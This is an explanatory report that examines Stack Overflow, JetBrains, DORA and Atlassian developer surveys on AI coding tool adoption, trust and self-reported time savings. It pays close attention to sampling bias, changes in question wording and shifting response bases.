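# What developer surveys show about perceived AI productivity and trust in AI coding tools

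## Who answers the surveys, and how many use AI

Developer surveys are large online questionnaires for people who write software, covering their programming languages, tools, employers and pay. Many of the figures in circulation about AI coding tools come from two of these surveys. AI coding tools are any software that uses a language model to write, explain, test or fix code, from chatbots and autocomplete to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has run its Developer Survey every year since 2011 and added questions about AI tools in 2023. JetBrains, a company that sells code editors and other programming software, has run its Developer Ecosystem Survey since 2017. Both companies publish summary charts and anonymized individual answers, which anyone can download and use to recalculate the results.

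Both surveys use self-selected samples, meaning that the companies advertise a questionnaire and analyze the answers of whoever fills it in. They cannot draw a random sample because no register of the world's developers exists. People's willingness to answer may depend on what the survey is trying to measure, which would bias the results.

### Stack Overflow's shrinking sample

Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Our World in Data cautions in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to see the survey. In 2023, 92.5% of respondents visited the site regularly, according to Stack Overflow's *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023).

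That dependence on the website has become more awkward as the sample has shrunk. About 90,000 people answered in 2023, 65,000 in 2024 and 49,000 in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, about two-thirds fewer than in 2023.

The smaller number is not a serious problem by itself. A random sample of 30,903 would give percentages with a margin of error of less than one point, but only if every developer was equally likely to answer. If 80 out of 100 developers use AI tools, and all the non-users but only half the users answer, the survey will show 40 users among 60 respondents, or 67%. If all the users but only half the non-users answer, it will show 80 among 90, or 89%. Surveying ten times as many developers would not reduce either error if the response rates stayed the same.

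AI users may have become harder for Stack Overflow to survey, because developers who ask a chatbot have no need to visit the site and so may never see the invitation. Stack Overflow reports in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that 64% visit less for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the sources behind AI answers. Those percentages come only from people who answered the survey, so they miss anyone who has left the site for good. The bias could also run the other way, since developers who dislike AI may be less willing to complete a questionnaire with so many questions about it. The survey data cannot show which effect is larger.

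The headline sample is also much bigger than the base of any single percentage, meaning the number of people it is calculated from. Stack Overflow asked 103 questions in 2026. Of the respondents, 21,115 gave the size of their employer, 18,876 rated their job satisfaction, and 14,428, fewer than half of the total, said how favorably they view AI tools. Analysts narrow the base further to describe working programmers. An earlier edition of the Our World in Data series, which kept only professional developers, had between 26,004 and 67,237 respondents a year. A change of base can change a percentage even if no developer's habits or opinions have changed, which matters a good deal for the figures on favorability and trust.

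### JetBrains' weighted sample

JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) recruited respondents more widely and then adjusted the results. The survey was open from April to June 2025. JetBrains recruited through Google, X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Quora, Chinese platforms such as Zhihu, and its own channels, and asked respondents to share the link with their peers. The questionnaire had 585 questions and was available in ten languages. Each person saw only the questions that fitted their earlier answers, and spent 30 minutes on average.

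JetBrains first removed suspicious responses using 34 criteria, which caught, for example, questionnaires filled in too fast and respondents aged 18 to 20 who claimed more than 16 years of professional experience. Where two responses came from the same internet address and were more than 75% identical, the company kept the more complete one. That left 24,534 developers from 194 countries and regions. The 2024 edition had 23,262, according to JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2024* (2024), so the sample size held steady while Stack Overflow's was falling.

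JetBrains then weighted the responses, which means counting some more than others. For example, if a country has 10% of the world's developers but supplies 5% of the responses, each response from it counts double. JetBrains did the weighting in three stages.

1. It took the respondents who had come through outside channels, who lean less toward its own customers, and weighted them so that each of 19 regions had its estimated share of the world's professional developers.
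2. It set students and unemployed people at 17% in every country, to stay consistent with the previous year.
3. From this outside group it worked out target shares for each region: how many people use each of more than 30 programming languages, how many use JetBrains products, how many have never heard of them. It then added the respondents from its own channels and from advertisements aimed at users of particular languages, and solved a system of more than 30 linear equations and inequalities to find a weight for every person that would reproduce the targets.

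Many sets of weights could satisfy such a system. JetBrains chose the one with the least variance, which limits how much a few respondents can influence the result.

Even then, JetBrains suspected that its customers were more likely to respond, so it multiplied their share of the responses by 0.9. A 40% share, for example, would have counted as 36%. JetBrains gives no calculation for that factor and concedes that some bias is likely to remain. A more serious gap for this report is that none of the weighting variables measures interest in AI. The weighting treats an AI enthusiast and a skeptic the same if they share a country, job, programming language and editor. If enthusiasts are more likely to click on the advertisement, none of the three stages corrects for their overrepresentation.

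JetBrains guarded against that in AI Pulse, a separate survey whose second wave reached more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) explains that the advertisements presented it as a survey about tools for work and did not mention AI, and most did not mention JetBrains either. JetBrains recruited mainly through Instagram, and through Zhihu in China, and about 16% of responses came from its own research panel. It set regional quotas and then weighted the answers to match its 2025 survey on region, coding experience and familiarity with its products, so any error in the 2025 survey on those three points carries over.

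JetBrains ran its tenth Developer Ecosystem Survey between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) reports first results from more than 15,000 professional developers.

### What the two companies sell

Both companies have a financial interest in the survey results. Stack Overflow licenses its archive of human-written questions and answers to AI developers, and advertises it as "verified, technical knowledge to boost AI performance and trust." A finding that programmers use AI constantly but want a reliable human source behind it could help sell that product. In its 2026 summary, Stack Overflow writes that for 93% of respondents, checking an AI answer depends on cited sources. That figure combines the 52% who called sources very important, the 27% who called them important and the 14% who called them somewhat important.

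JetBrains sells AI coding tools, including JetBrains AI Assistant and an agent named Junie, and gives customers access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic inside its editors. Its posts on adoption partly promote these products. The company benefits if managers believe that AI tools are standard equipment. It also benefits if they believe that developers want to mix agents from several suppliers, because its editors are built to host those agents. Still, it publishes some unflattering numbers, reporting that 11% of developers used AI Assistant or Junie in January 2026 and that around 9% used its AI products by the summer. Its commercial interest probably affects its choice of questions and headlines more than its counts.

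### How many developers use AI tools

Adoption here means the share of respondents who say they use AI tools. The figure in headlines is often larger because it includes people who only plan to use them. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the narrower figure over time, and the gap between the two figures is largest in the early years.

| Stack Overflow survey | Use AI tools | Use or plan to use them | Difference |
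|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 70% | 26 points |
| 2024 | 62% | 76% | 14 points |
| 2025 | 79% | 84% | 5 points |

The share of respondents who either used AI tools or planned to rose by 14 points in two years, while the share who reported using them rose by 35 points. By the end of that period, few respondents were still only planning to use them. This is consistent with most of the earlier planners having started, although the survey does not track the same individuals from year to year.

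Part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 may come from a change in the answer options. Through 2024, respondents could say that they did or did not use AI tools. In 2025 Stack Overflow split the "yes" answer into daily use, weekly use, and use once a month or less. A developer who uses a chatbot a few times a year might have answered "no" before but chosen the least frequent option in 2025. Among people learning to code, reported use rose from 63.0% in 2024 to 73.3% in 2025, but the 2025 total includes 15.1% in the least frequent group. Without that group, it would have fallen to 58.2%. Most occasional users presumably would have answered "yes" to the old question too, so the growth is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Daily use is a more reliable measure of how widely the tools had spread, and almost half of all respondents reported it in 2025.

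In JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025), 85% of developers regularly used AI tools for coding, and 62% relied on at least one coding assistant, agent or AI code editor rather than a general chatbot alone. The two surveys recruited developers very differently, yet their results for AI use in the same year were within six points of each other. This is decent evidence that around four in five developers were using AI by mid-2025.

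In the January 2026 AI Pulse survey, JetBrains found that 90% regularly used at least one AI tool at work and 74% used specialized tools for developers. These figures are five and twelve points higher than in 2025, but they are not directly comparable because the 2025 survey gave students and unemployed people a weight of 17%, whereas AI Pulse covered only professionals. *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a short item on the Chinese technology news site DoNews, covers JetBrains' full 2026 report, which appeared on November 27. It reports that 96% of employed developers use at least one AI tool at work, based on a survey of 28,945 people. The item is labeled as AI-generated, so this figure needs caution, though the item's shares for the two leading coding tools match those JetBrains published in August.

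Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, so that year's figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones. From 2023 to 2025 it asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked about the use of "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" and offered a checklist of kinds of tool, with a separate box for people who use none. Our World in Data counts everyone who ticked at least one kind. Both changes would push the percentage up, because a list of examples tends to remind people of tools they use, and "your role at work" includes using a chatbot to draft emails, which "your development process" arguably did not. The new wording also excludes hobby programming, though that should matter less among professionals.

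The definition of a professional changed as well. Earlier surveys let respondents describe themselves as "a developer by profession." The 2026 survey dropped that item, and Our World in Data now counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. This change may have added scientists who program all day and removed engineering managers who rarely write code. The 2026 point on the chart therefore starts a new series, and the difference between it and the 2025 value does not measure growth.

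Another 2026 figure does not fill the gap either. Stack Overflow writes that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. This measures intensity of use, and it is unclear whether the base is all respondents or only daily users, because the company's post announcing the results describes the heaviest group, at four hours or more, as a third of *daily users*.

### The spread of agents

Stack Overflow first asked about AI agents in 2025, when 31% of respondents used them and 38% had no plans to. It reports that 59% of respondents to a smaller pulse survey in April 2026 used agents. Use was concentrated among daily AI users and people in more senior roles. If either group made up a larger share of respondents in the pulse survey than in the annual one, the increase from 31% to 59% overstates the change.

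JetBrains' data leave little doubt that the growth was real. Between January and the May–July survey, the share of professional developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at work rose from 18% to 39%, and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%. The share using GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool and had long led the market, fell from 29% to 21%.

JetBrains found that 90% of developers used coding agents at work weekly and 68% daily, only about a month after Stack Overflow reported 59%. The 31-point gap is too large to be plausibly explained by growth over a few weeks. Some of it must come from the samples, since JetBrains reports on people in programming jobs and Stack Overflow's surveys are open to anyone. Much of the rest probably comes from what counts as an "agent". In January, JetBrains found that 74% of developers used specialized AI tools of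 any kind, including assistants and editors as well as agents. For agent use alone to reach 90% by the summer, either many developers started using such tools within half a year, or assistants had gained agent features and respondents now counted them as agents.

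## Whether developers like and trust AI tools

Developers may use AI tools without liking them or trusting their output. For example, a developer may use a chatbot every day because an employer pays for it, and still check every line it writes. Stack Overflow therefore asks about attitudes separately from use. Its favorability question begins "How favorable is your stance on using AI tools" and its trust question begins "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools". From 2023 to 2025 both ended "as part of your development workflow?" Favorability here means the share who answered "favorable" or "very favorable", and trust in accuracy means the share who said they somewhat or highly trust the output.

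*Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) reviews questions used to study such tools. It classifies the favorability question as a measure of openness to AI and puts trust in accuracy in a separate category. Results from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) support that separation, since people learning to code were more likely than professionals to trust AI output (37% against 32%) but less likely to view AI tools favorably (53% against 61%).

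### The published figures

The table combines Stack Overflow's *2023 Developer Survey* (2023), Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Stack Overflow survey | Favorable | Trust accuracy | Distrust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | 62% | new question | new question |

Two of these figures are slightly high because Stack Overflow seems to have added rounded percentages. The exact values are 76.3% for favorability in 2023 and 30.4% for distrust in 2024.

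The company titled its 2025 press release Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, although "all time" covered only three surveys. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives different figures, with trust falling from 40% to 29%. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, gave nearly the same figures in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. These figures appear to cover only the people who chose "somewhat trust", 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, and to leave out the roughly 3% who chose "highly trust". Either way, the drop is about ten points. Stack Overflow's 2023 press release was also inconsistent, giving trust as 48% in its title and 42% in its text.

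### A change in who answered

A more serious problem is that the base of respondents for both questions changed between 2024 and 2025. Comparing the number of answers to each question with the number of people who used or planned to use AI tools shows the change.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question on AI use | 87,973 | 60,907 | 33,662 |
| Used AI tools or planned to | 61,752 | about 46,000 | about 28,200 |
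| Used AI tools | 39,042 | about 37,600 | about 26,400 |
| Answered the favorability question | 61,501 | 45,873 | 33,412 |
| Answered the trust question | 61,396 | 37,302 | 33,244 |

In 2024 the number of people who answered the favorability question almost equaled the number who used AI tools or planned to, and the number who answered the trust question almost equaled the number who used them. Stack Overflow must therefore have shown each question only to the matching group. In 2025 nearly everyone answered all three questions, including the 16% who did not use AI tools and had no plans to.

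The percentages in Stack Overflow's 2023 trust chart are based on 61,396 responses, the sum of its five answers. The chart's label wrongly gives 39,042, the number of current users. The 1,751 people who highly trusted AI output are 2.85% of 61,396, which matches the printed percentage, but would be 4.5% of 39,042. Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) also describes the group as "those using or planning to use AI tools."

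The trust figure covers a different group each year: people who used AI tools or planned to in 2023, only those who used them in 2024, and almost all respondents in 2025. Even the apparent stability from 42% in 2023 to 43% in 2024 is uncertain. If planners trusted the tools less than users did in 2023, trust among users was above 42% that year and may have fallen by 2024.

### How much of the 2025 fall could be real

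People who refuse to use AI tools probably think less of them than users do. Including the refusers would lower both percentages even if no user's opinion changed. The size of that effect depends on how the newly included respondents answered each question. The published charts don't show those answers, but simple arithmetic puts limits on the effect.

The 2025 favorability figure is a weighted average of two groups. Users and planners, whom Stack Overflow would also have asked in 2024, made up 83.8% of respondents, and refusers made up 16.2%:

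59.7% = 0.838 × (favorability among users and planners) + 0.162 × (favorability among refusers)

If no refusers viewed AI tools favorably, favorability among users and planners was 59.7 / 0.838 = 71.2%. If refusers were as favorable as everyone else, it was 59.7%. The 2024 trust figure covers only users. Users made up 78.5% of respondents in 2025, so trust among them that year was at most 32.7 / 0.785 = 41.7%.

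| | 2024 | 2025, if nobody outside the 2024 base answered positively | 2025, if they answered like everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 71.9% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| Trust accuracy | 43.0% | 41.7% | 32.7% |

The fall in trust in 2025 could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full reported amount. The rise in distrust is just as uncertain. If every non-user distrusted AI output, distrust among users was 30.8%, compared with 30.4% the year before.

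These are limits, not estimates, and small departures from them change the result substantially. If one in five non-users trusted AI output, trust among users was about 36%, and roughly two-thirds of the reported fall was real. At least some non-users probably did trust it, since a quarter of them said they planned to start using AI tools soon.

Other answers suggest a real but smaller decline. Stack Overflow also asks how well AI tools handle complex tasks. In 2024, when only users of the tools answered, 36% rated them good or very good. The 2025 figure was 30%, but Stack Overflow had added an option for people who did not use AI for complex tasks or did not know, and 17% chose it. Among those who gave a rating, the share who rated the tools well was again about 36%, while the share who rated them badly rose from 43% to about 48%. This comparison is rough, because some users will have chosen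 the new option too, but it suggests that users' opinions of the tools worsened somewhat.

Among people learning to code, favorability fell from 72.2% to 52.8%, and the new base of respondents can explain only part of that fall. Users and planners made up 80.5% of learners in 2025, so favorability among them was at most 65.6%, which assumes that no other learner was favorable. That is still at least six and a half points below the earlier figure, though a change in which learners chose to take the survey could explain the remaining difference.

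Stack Overflow publishes individual survey answers that could be used to calculate exact trust and favorability figures for AI tool users alone in all three years, but no one appears to have published these figures.

### The new questions of 2026

In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced the trust question. The new one begins "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" and no longer mentions accuracy. Respondents chose among six statements, most of which describe conditions for trusting AI.

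| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it for many tasks, important work decisions included | 6.6% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it only for low-risk work | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and reports that 87% had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year." The two figures are not comparable. The 2025 figure was 33%, and it covered people who trusted the accuracy of AI output without any stated condition. Someone who thinks AI code is often wrong, but uses it when a quick test will expose the errors, would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same person would naturally choose the statement about easy verification,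 which Stack Overflow counts as trust, so the percentage could rise sharply without anyone changing their opinion.

Counting only the 22.9% who trusted AI for many tasks would instead suggest that trust fell, since that share is ten percentage points below the 2025 trust figure. That comparison would be no better, because many people who "somewhat trust" a tool would still want to verify its output. The 2026 results show how developers set conditions on their trust, but they cannot extend the earlier series.

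The group of people answering probably changed again too. More than a fifth of those who answered the 2025 usage question did not use AI tools, but only 74 people chose the 2026 option for those who were unsure or did not use them. Either Stack Overflow showed the 2026 question mainly to AI users, or many non-users chose "I do not trust it for most work tasks".

The rise in favorability from 60% to 62% is small, and some or all of it could come from a base with fewer refusers. Stack Overflow also reworded the scale, replacing "favorable" with "somewhat favorable" and "unfavorable" with "somewhat unfavorable." Milder options are easier to choose, so both may have drawn people who would otherwise have picked a middle option. People who had been content with plain "favorable" may also have moved to "very favorable," which would help explain its rise from 23% to 32%.

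If the 2026 respondents were mostly users, the closest earlier comparison is 2024, when only developers who used or planned to use AI tools answered. From 2024 to 2026, favorability fell from 72% to 62% and the unfavorable share rose from 6% to 22%. The milder wording could explain part of the rise in unfavorable answers, but it should have made favorable answers more common, so it doesn't easily explain why they fell. This is some evidence that developers who use AI tools liked them less in 2026 than in 2024, although the sample shrank by half and its makeup may have changed.

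### Google's DORA survey

DORA, a Google Cloud research program on how software teams work, asks about trust differently. Its latest survey, from 2025, covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). The survey asked "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work" over the previous three months, and the possible answers were "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal" (DORA, 2025, *Survey Questions*).

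TechTarget (2025) reports that 70% of respondents trusted AI output at least somewhat and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report* reports that 24% had high trust, which implies that close to half chose "somewhat".

Much of the gap between DORA's 70% trust figure and Stack Overflow's 33% from the same year may come from the answer options. Stack Overflow's scale ran from high trust to high distrust, with a neutral point in the middle. DORA's scale had no distrust side, so developers with mixed feelings, who might have picked the neutral option or "somewhat distrust" on Stack Overflow's form, had to choose some amount of trust or none at all. They could comfortably choose "somewhat". DORA also asked about output that people had encountered at work in recent months, which directed their attention to their own experience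 rather than to AI in general.

The two surveys also differ on the direction of change. TechTarget puts the share with little or no trust at 39.2% in 2024, so it fell by nine points while Stack Overflow was reporting an all-time low in trust. TechTarget nonetheless presents trust as a growing problem, because it compares the 70% with 87.9% for 2024. The 87.9% must include people who trusted AI "a little", since it adds up to 127% with the 39.2%. Without them, the 2024 share would be 60.8%, and trust rose to 70% in 2025. DORA's result does not prove that Stack Overflow's decline came only from the changed base, but it makes a steep loss of trust among all developers less likely.

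### Differences by experience and country

Stack Overflow describes experienced developers as the most cautious about accuracy, but the difference is small. In 2025, 31% of developers with more than ten years of work experience trusted AI output and 47% distrusted it, compared with 34% and 43% of those with one to five years.

Even this gap may arise because the figures include non-users. Among experienced developers, 77.5% used AI tools, compared with 85.1% of early-career developers. If none of the non-users trusted AI output, then 40% of users in each group did. Experience may therefore have more effect on whether developers use AI tools than on how much users trust them.

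Differences between countries are far larger. Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, Stack Overflow found that trust ranged from 56% in India and 41% in Ukraine down to 23% in the United Kingdom and 22% in Germany. Some of this may reflect national habits in answering rating scales, a common problem in international surveys. A shift in where respondents live does not seem to have caused the fall in the global average in 2025, although gaps this wide mean that such a shift could move the average by itself. India's share of respondents went from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.2% in Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), and Germany's went from 8.3% to 8.6%.

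### What developers complain about

In 2025, 66% of survey respondents said they had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took extra time. A fifth said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving, and 16% found it hard to understand how or why the code worked. Only 4% reported no problems with AI tools. Almost a quarter of respondents said they did not use AI tools regularly, so these problems were probably more common among regular users than the percentages suggest.

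Stack Overflow misstates the two leading results in its own announcement of the 2025 survey. It gives 45% as the share of respondents frustrated by almost-right answers and writes that 66% spend more time fixing such code. In fact, 66% is the share who had encountered almost-right solutions at all. The error matters because extra time spent fixing code would be important evidence about productivity. Respondents did not say how often they encountered these solutions or how much time they lost to them.

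Worries about AI agents are even more common. In the same survey, 87% said they were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents, and 81% about security and privacy. Most of these people had little or no experience of agents at work, since 28,930 answered and only about 9,900 respondents had said they used them. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) also found that hallucinations (false output presented as fact) were the main difficulty with agents. Its respondents were more divided on privacy, with one group very concerned, another unconcerned, and few in between.

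### Why people use tools they distrust

A 2025 survey of developers who work with Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, found the same combination of heavy use and low trust seen among Stack Overflow's respondents. Of the Solidity developers, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output.

A developer could reasonably distrust an AI tool's accuracy and still use it all day, because they can check the code before using it. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand. An AI tool drafts it after 2 minutes of prompting, and testing the draft takes 5 minutes. If the draft is wrong, the developer discards it and writes the function by hand. If the tool is right 60% of the time, the average is 7 minutes plus 40% of 30 minutes, or 19 minutes. The tool saves time on average as long as it is right more than 23% of the time.

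The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. If a proper check takes 25 minutes instead of 5, the same tool raises the average to 39 minutes, and it would have to be right 90% of the time to break even. This fits the most popular answer in 2026, chosen by nearly half of respondents, that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. It also helps explain why developers so often complain about almost-right code. A subtle mistake takes longer to find than one that makes the code fail immediately, and the check may miss it altogether.

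Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted the latest trends in AI* (2026) reports a pulse survey on learning in which only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. Lack of trust in the results was the leading barrier to learning with AI, named by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Daily users may worry less because practice has taught them when to check, or they may use AI daily because they trusted it more from the start, and a single survey can't show which.

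## How much time developers say AI saves

Surveys about AI tools use "productivity" to describe answers to four different questions: whether developers hope for a gain, whether AI has changed how they work, whether they agree that they have become more productive, and how many hours they save. Only the hours saved can be used to estimate speedup, and doing so requires information the surveys don't provide.

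### Hopes and changes in how people work

In 2024 Stack Overflow asked users of AI tools, "what are the MOST important benefits you are hoping to achieve?" Of the 36,894 people who answered, 81% ticked "increase productivity". Respondents could tick as many benefits as they liked, and those who had gained nothing so far could still tick this one, but Stack Overflow calls it the biggest benefit that developers identify. Professionals chose it more often than people learning to code (83% against 74%), which fits a question about goals, since learners have less output to increase.

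Stack Overflow (2024) wrote that developers had said in May 2024 that AI improved the quality of their time but didn't necessarily save them any. In the company's annual survey that year, 13% said that AI tools created more work for their company or team.

The 2025 survey asked whether AI tools or agents had "changed how you complete development work in the past year". Of 31,636 respondents, 16% answered "to a great extent" and 35% "somewhat". Another 41% had seen little or no change, and 7% said their work had changed for reasons other than AI. Stack Overflow combines the first two groups and reports that 52% of developers agree that AI has had "a positive effect on their productivity". But the question didn't ask whether the change was for the better, so a developer who now spends more time fixing AI-generated code could also have answered "to a great extent".

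Tech Brew (2025) introduced a second error by reporting that a little over half of *agent users* saw a positive effect on their productivity. The 52% is a share of a group more than three times as large as the group that used agents. The larger group includes people who use no AI tools, who made up more than a fifth of respondents to the question on AI use. If none of them reported a change, about 66% of AI users reported one.

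### Agreement that productivity rose

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked directly about productivity only in a set of statements about agents. The table combines "strongly" and "somewhat" answers from 12,823 people.

| Effect of AI agents | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced time spent on specific development tasks | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Increased my productivity | 69% | 20% | 11% |
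| Helped me automate repetitive tasks | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| Accelerated my learning | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Helped me solve complex problems | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Improved the quality of my code | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Improved collaboration within my team | 17% | 41% | 42% |

Stack Overflow describes these respondents as agent users, although only about 9,900 people said they used agents. The rest may be people who use AI only for autocomplete, whom Stack Overflow counted separately.

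Every statement is favorable to agents, and people tend to agree with survey statements. That tendency can't explain the whole result, because most respondents did not agree that agents had improved their code or teamwork. The answers on productivity and time are almost identical, so many respondents may think of productivity as speed. If so, the lower figure for code quality matters, because producing poor code faster can create repair work outside the task the developer had in mind.

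DORA's question is better balanced. It reads "In the last 3 months, how has AI impacted your productivity at work?" and has seven possible answers, from "extremely decreased" through "no impact" to "extremely increased". More than 80% of respondents in 2025 reported an increase, according to Salva, and 59% reported better code quality. Both shares are higher than Stack Overflow's, perhaps because DORA asked about all AI tools and included a "slightly increased" option. Someone with a small gain might have chosen "neutral" on Stack Overflow's form. Because the 80% includes slight increases, it could reflect mostly slight gains or mostly large ones.

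DORA also asked how much current AI tools *could* affect a respondent's productivity, which separates expectations from experience. It asked separately about the team's productivity. JetBrains asked which benefits developers had seen, and 74% named increased productivity and 69% named faster coding (Krill, 2025).

These answers depend on what each respondent means by productivity, and developers have no agreed measure to check their impressions against. JetBrains' *The State of Developer Experience and Developer Productivity* found that 66% of respondents were not confident that the metrics used to measure their productivity were representative.

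The answers do not form a trend either, because Stack Overflow asked about hopes for AI in 2024 and about changes and agents in 2025. The AI section of its 2026 overview covers use, attitudes and trust but has no productivity figure.

### Hours saved

JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten developers who use AI for coding and development said it saved them at least an hour a week, and one in five said it saved them eight hours or more. Since 85% of developers in the 2025 survey used AI regularly, roughly three-quarters of all developers saved at least an hour a week and about one in six saved eight or more.

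JetBrains' results imply that about seven in ten AI users saved between one and eight hours, a range too wide to show the typical saving. If everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average would be 2.3 hours. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, puts the average at 3.9 hours, which is compatible with JetBrains' results.

Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking program Jira, published a far higher figure. In its report *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week.

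| Hours saved per week | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

Even if everyone saved only the minimum for their group, the average would be 11 hours, more than a quarter of a 40-hour week. A companion post, Atlassian (2025), reports that 99% of developers save time, which is the same as the share who saved at least four hours. Among JetBrains' AI users, about one in ten saved less than one hour.

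The share of developers who save more than eight hours differs by at least 48 percentage points between the two surveys, since anyone who saves more than ten hours also saves more than eight. Timing can't explain the gap, because Atlassian ran its survey in March 2025 and JetBrains began its own in April.

The Atlassian and JetBrains samples differ a great deal, but the most obvious differences don't explain the gap. The research firm Wakefield recruited Atlassian's 3,500 respondents, half of them managers, by email in the United States, Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and India. JetBrains surveyed a far wider sample, in which students and unemployed people made up 17% after weighting. Even if none of that group reported saving eight hours, the share among everyone else would be only about 24%. Enthusiasm for AI in India can't explain the gap either. Atlassian's margins of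 error imply about 500 Indian respondents, a seventh of the total. Even if all of them reported saving more than ten hours, about 63% of the other respondents must have done so too.

The wording probably matters more. Atlassian asked about time saved across the whole working week on tasks that people would otherwise do manually, including searching for information, testing and writing documentation. Developers who use AI to write documentation they would otherwise have skipped might count hours as saved even though their week is no shorter. The answer options may also have raised the estimates. Few people record the hours they save, and people who are unsure of an amount tend to treat the middle of a scale as normal. Atlassian's middle option was 11–20 hours, and nearly half of developers chose it.

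Both sponsors sell AI products and benefit from reports of large savings, so a commercial motive alone doesn't explain why one figure is so much higher. Atlassian has a particular interest in work outside coding, because it sells software for project management, documentation and search. Its report recommends its own AI tools for reducing the time developers lose to finding information. Half of developers said they lost ten or more hours a week to inefficiencies. Finding information was the leading cause, although it was also their most common use of AI outside coding.

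Atlassian presents the managers' answers as confirmation, but describes them inconsistently. It says in one place that 70% of managers said AI saved their developers more than a quarter of their time, and in another that the same 70% said their team "as a whole" saved at least ten hours a week. The first would mean about ten hours a week per person, while the second could mean little more than one hour each in a team of eight.

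The reported jump from 2024 is also unreliable. The 2024 survey asked how much AI tools improved productivity, not how many hours they saved, and 30% answered "not at all". Atlassian now writes that only 38% reported any time saving that year. That figure counts only those who answered "moderately", "very" or "extremely", and leaves out the 32% who reported a slight improvement.

A year later the share saving ten or more hours had dropped from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) also reports that savings fell. Developers took up agents rapidly over the same period, so their true savings probably shrank by much less than this, if at all. A change in the respondents or the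 question could have contributed to the drop. Developers may also have stopped counting some savings as they got used to AI and no longer compared each task with doing it by hand. The 26% is much closer to JetBrains' one in five, so the 68% looks like the outlier.

### From hours saved to speedup

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2 means the task takes half as long. Calculating speedup from hours saved per week also requires knowing how many hours the developer still spent on the same work that week.

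Suppose a developer with a 40-hour week reports saving eight hours. If they still work 40 hours and spend the saved time on more of the same work, they complete what would have taken 48 hours without AI, a speedup of 48/40 = 1.2. If they do the same work as before and stop after 32 hours, the speedup is 40/32 = 1.25. The two results are close for small savings and differ more as the savings grow.

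| Hours saved per week | Speedup if the developer still works 40 hours | Speedup if the same work takes less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 1.75 | 4.00 |

Taken literally, most JetBrains respondents' answers imply that they work between 1.03 and 1.25 times as fast with AI. The 3% of developers in Atlassian's survey who reported saving more than 30 hours would be working at least 1.75 times as fast, and possibly more than four times as fast.

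These are speedups for the whole week, which can be very different from the speedup in coding. Atlassian cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which developers spent 16% of their time writing code, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. If coding took that long without AI, a tool that doubled coding speed would save 3.2 hours, for a speedup of only 1.09 over the whole week. A tool that wrote all the code instantly would save 6.4 hours, for a speedup of 1.19, so nobody with that schedule could save eight hours on coding alone. A developer who used to code for 20 hours a week could save eight by finishing the same work in 12, which would be a speedup of 1.67 in coding and 1.25 over the week.

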